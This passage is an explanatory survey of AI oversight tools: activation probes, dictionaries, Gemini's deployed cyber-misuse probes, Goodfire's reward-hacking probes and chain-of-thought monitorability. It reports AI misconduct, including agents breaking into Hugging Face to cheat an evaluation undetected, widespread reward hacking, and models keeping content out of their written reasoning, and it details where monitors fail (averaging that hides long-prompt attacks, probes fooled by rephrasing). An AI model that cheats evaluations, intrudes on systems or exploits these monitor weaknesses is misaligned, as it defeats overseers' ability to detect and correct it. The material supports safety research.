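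Published results are mixed, though more of them are negative. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Heindrich and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that dictionaries generalise poorly across tasks. They also cite Wu and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, as evidence that dictionaries perform poorly in practical applications. Cheng and colleagues, however, describe work in which dictionary entries, reduced to "on" or "off", detected toxic text better than raw activations did because they transferred better.

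Suresh and colleagues offer some newer support for dictionaries. Among the 100 entries most correlated with successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), an average of 10.2 were active on successful attempts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. Choosing entries by that correlation made some gap inevitable, but successful jailbreaks also activated more entries overall. The researchers then trained the model to bring its entry activations on successful jailbreaks closer to those on failed ones, and the success rate on new prompts fell from 46% to 7%. This is a strong result for changing a model, but it doesn't show that a dictionary detects jailbreaks better than a linear probe on the same activations.

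A direct test would train three linear probes to detect the same property on the same labelled hard tasks, using the activation $x$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the remainder $x - \hat{x}$. If only the probe on the reconstruction fails, the dictionary is leaving out that property. Repeating the test on easy tasks would show whether the dictionary leaves out more as difficulty increases. Until developers have such results for their own models, a linear probe on the raw activation is the safer default, and a dictionary is more useful for finding candidate properties to monitor.

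### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team is now putting more effort into tools that translate activations into text. In the December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get, while translation is making progress. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

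Text has an advantage over a fixed dictionary on complex inputs because a sentence can describe a new combination of ideas, such as a plan to pass a test by changing the test file, even if no dictionary entry exists for it. But a fluent description can be wrong, and readers may find it more convincing than a number. The entries in Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries, for example, also received descriptions that scored well.

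Researchers could test these tools on hard tasks by using problems with known intermediate results, such as arithmetic with several operations that the model solves without writing out any steps. They could check whether the tool's description includes the right intermediate number as often with five operations as with two. To find out whether that number comes from the activation or is inferred from the question, they could swap in an activation from a different problem and see whether the description changes to match.

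## Deployed probes: long inputs and cheating in coding tasks

Google DeepMind runs activation probes on requests to Gemini, its main language model, to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. Standard probes trained on short prompts missed most attacks inside very long ones. Changing how the probes combine their scores fixed this.

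The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long prompts, the researchers added whole code repositories until the text came close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request appears at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. These prompts are hard only because they are long, since the request is as plain as in a short prompt.

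### From token scores to one verdict

A probe scores every token, and the developer has to combine these scores into one for the whole prompt, a step called pooling. The simplest way is to average them:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +10 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average score is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

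An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. With $y_j$ as the activation after a small neural network has transformed it, the score is

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}},$$

where $q$ sets a token's weight and $v$ sets its score. This helps, but length can still overwhelm it. If each harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 tokens hold 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 14% in one of 900,000. Training on short prompts gives the probe little reason to learn more extreme weights.

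The opposite approach is to use only the highest-scoring token. Additional tokens can't lower the highest score, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm, as each step of a response does. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 harmless tokens and 59% for 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for most of their further tests. Their probe slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes the weighted average within each window, and reports the highest:

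$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is a token's weight and $v_j$ its score. A single stray token has less influence here than on a plain maximum, unless it also gets most of the weight in its window. A harmful request can fill a window wherever it stands.

### The signal survives in long prompts

The table compares these designs with Gemini models that read the prompt and judge it directly. The last column shows the weighted average error across all tests, including those on short prompts and conversations.

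| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest token | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
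| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The first two rows use the same training method and differ only in pooling. The moving average gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous running average, so it reacts to a short burst of high scores. With this pooling, a linear probe trained on short prompts caught 98% of the long attacks but also flagged many harmless prompts. The rolling windows kept nearly all of the improvement with far fewer false alarms.

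The direction for harmful requests was therefore still readable in prompts of about a million tokens, but the averaging obscured it. Sparser activations on long inputs are unlikely to have caused the failure, because these probes read a middle layer and the sparsity appears mainly in the last layers.

Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations don't fit in the training chips' memory. The researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. The best design performed about as well as the rolling windows, but its result is weaker evidence of transfer from short prompts to long ones, because AlphaEvolve's feedback included results on some long prompts.

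Probe design matters less when the training and test data come from the same source. On a set of public classification tasks where they did, plain logistic regression had a median AUROC only about 0.03 below that of the best design.

Failures on long prompts were easier to fix than failures on some other kinds of input. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story, compared with 21% for Flash. Only 41 of the 3,175 prompts in the training data were multi-turn attacks, which may explain part of the gap on those attacks.

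### Error rates and running costs

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would raise more than 70 false alarms for every attack it caught, so blocking every flagged request would affect mostly innocent users.

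Kramár and colleagues write that one of the probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results Flash and Pro have lower errors than any probe. The ranking depends on how heavily the error measure weights missed attacks. When they counted missed attacks only a fifth as much, the rolling-window probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. That weighting also raised the threshold, so the probe missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%.

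Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the prompt. Developers can also combine the two in a cascade, using the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high and sending the other prompts to a language model. The error was lowest when Flash judged about 8% of the prompts. A cascade that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also had a lower error than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap.

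A cascade can't correct the probe when it gives an attack a very low score, because the attack is never sent to the language model. This could matter on hard tasks, where a probe trained on easy ones may make this mistake. To find such cases, a developer could also send the language model a small random sample of low-scoring prompts.

### Harmful meaning or alarming words

A probe can also fail on new data because it learned the wrong thing in training. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary instructions in seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen requests from the same datasets, but the probes caught only 0% to 43% of the requests in two other malicious collections. Probes on larger models were no more reliable. For example, one kind of probe caught 13% and 17% of the two collections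 on Llama-3.1-70B, and 29% and 42% on the 8B model.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had relied heavily on the typical phrasing of malicious requests. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

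When the researchers asked three models directly whether requests were harmful, each got at least 96% right, so those models could tell the difference. Reading a middle layer instead of the last one didn't solve the problem, nor did replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network. The failure comes more from the training data than from the activations, so developers may be able to fix it by collecting better data.

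Classifiers that counted only words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy, usually above 95%. The 2025 version of Wang and colleagues' paper makes this comparison only on familiar data, unlike the 2026 version that Tsatsos cites.

Part of the collapse may come from the threshold, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, although the probes' AUROC there was still 0.67 to 0.84. A new threshold might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

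Tsatsos also tested text-only classifiers on new data. The best one, which counted short sequences of letters, had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.64, and the probes beat it by 0.20 for one model but only 0.03 for another. These probes use information beyond the wording, but how much depends on the model and the test.

The Gemini probes may be less vulnerable to this problem because their training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as ones about how a well-known breach worked. In testing, the rolling-window probe flagged 7% of such questions, half as many as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with other probes and with language models, but not with word counts. That comparison would show how much the activations contribute.

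### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's probes for reward hacking have to transfer from simple code examples to the work of full agents. Part of the company's motivation was a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without being caught.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. The behaviours it describes include copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that the task is an evaluation. Recognising an evaluation isn't cheating by itself, so the rate depends heavily on which behaviours one counts as reward hacking.

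The researchers found the direction by comparing averages. If $\bar h_{\text{hack}}$ is the mean activation over simple synthetic code examples with reward hacking, and $\bar h_{\text{honest}}$ is the mean over examples without it, the direction and the score are

$$d = \bar h_{\text{hack}} - \bar h_{\text{honest}}, \qquad s(h) = d \cdot h.$$

This method is less prone than logistic regression to fitting accidental patterns because it doesn't tune each weight to separate the training examples. But any consistent difference between the two groups becomes part of $d$. If all the cheating examples mentioned tests and the honest ones didn't, $d$ would partly represent tests.

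To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for internet texts that activate it most strongly. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another describes a program meant to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, which cheated by hiding the information it needed in a barely visible signal. Neither text looks like the training code, which is evidence that the direction represents a broader idea than a few programming terms.

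However, both texts are about cheating and nobody in them is cheating at that moment, so the direction may also respond to cheating as a topic. If so, a monitor would raise false alarms when an agent repairs a flawed test or summarises an article on reward hacking. Honest runs on such tasks would be a good test of this, just as harmless questions with alarming words are a good test of misuse probes.

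Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. Tsatsos also writes that they transfer to evaluation environments outside the training data, but this is a summary of the same research, not a separate test. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a replication by an outside group would be stronger evidence. High accuracy can also be misleading when cheating is so common. If 96% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

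This kind of transfer might work better than transfer for truth probes, which may have failed on three-operation arithmetic because the model hadn't worked out the answer. To represent that it is copying an answer, a model only has to keep track of what it is doing, which may be just as easy on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Researchers could test this by sorting an agent's runs by length, or by how often the model solves the task honestly, and comparing the probe's AUROC between the groups. They should try several pooling methods, because agent transcripts can have millions of tokens and averaging could hide a brief act of cheating, as it hid the attacks in long Gemini prompts.

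A reliable probe could pause a run while the model is cheating, or help developers find impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Cost is a strong argument for probes here. According to Goodfire, Anthropic's recent investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read.

### Reading the chain of thought instead

Chain-of-thought monitors once seemed to have an advantage on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a standard transformer can't do a long series of reasoning steps without writing some of them down. While it processes one token, information only moves upward through a fixed number of layers. To build on a result from the top layers, the model has to write it as text and read it again, so the text serves as its working memory. The model may be able to solve an easy problem within those layers, without writing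 out any steps.

If so, chain-of-thought monitors should work best on the tasks that are hardest for probes. But even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to do a task, the text can leave out what the monitor needs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. For example, an agent might list the files it has to remember without writing why it wants to open them.

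It is also unclear from the argument how long a problem has to be before the model needs to write out its working, and that limit is rising. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the model took.

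AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

### Why better models write less

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities should make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Reasoning without writing improved when the base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text better, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase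 control over the written reasoning.

The researchers call both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but conclude that as models scale, their chains of thought will become harder to monitor. The first stage of training mainly aims to improve text prediction, so developers can't avoid this effect without giving up progress they want. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures.

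The same post mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends activations through the same layers several times. Each loop adds reasoning steps before the model has to write anything, so the working-memory argument applies only to longer problems. Looping could also complicate activation monitoring, because a layer would produce several activations for each token, and a probe trained on those from the first loop might not work on those from the third.

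### What is left for activation monitors

When an agent works out a hard step without writing it down, an overseer has to read its activations to catch the step before it shows in the agent's actions. Unwritten reasoning therefore makes oversight depend more on activation monitors on hard tasks, where there is less evidence that they work.

Early results on monitoring models that reason without words are fairly encouraging. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) studied models that replace written reasoning steps with a small number of activation vectors, which take less compute but can't be read as text. They tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint in the prompt, using mathematics and question answering. Success depended more on the task, and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals,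 than on whether the model reasoned in words. However, relying on a hint is simple, and a complicated plan could be much harder to detect.

Developers may also be able to keep written reasoning informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to keep as much information about its output as possible in its chain of thought. After this training, both activation probes and monitors that read the text predicted safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks. One likely reason the probes improved is that a model processes its own reasoning as it writes, so what it states there also enters its activations. If so, activation monitors would also lose some accuracy when models stop writing out their reasoning.

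AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) warns against assuming that activations will stay readable. It identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could get worse. It lists interpretable internal representations and reasoning in text among the properties that may not last.
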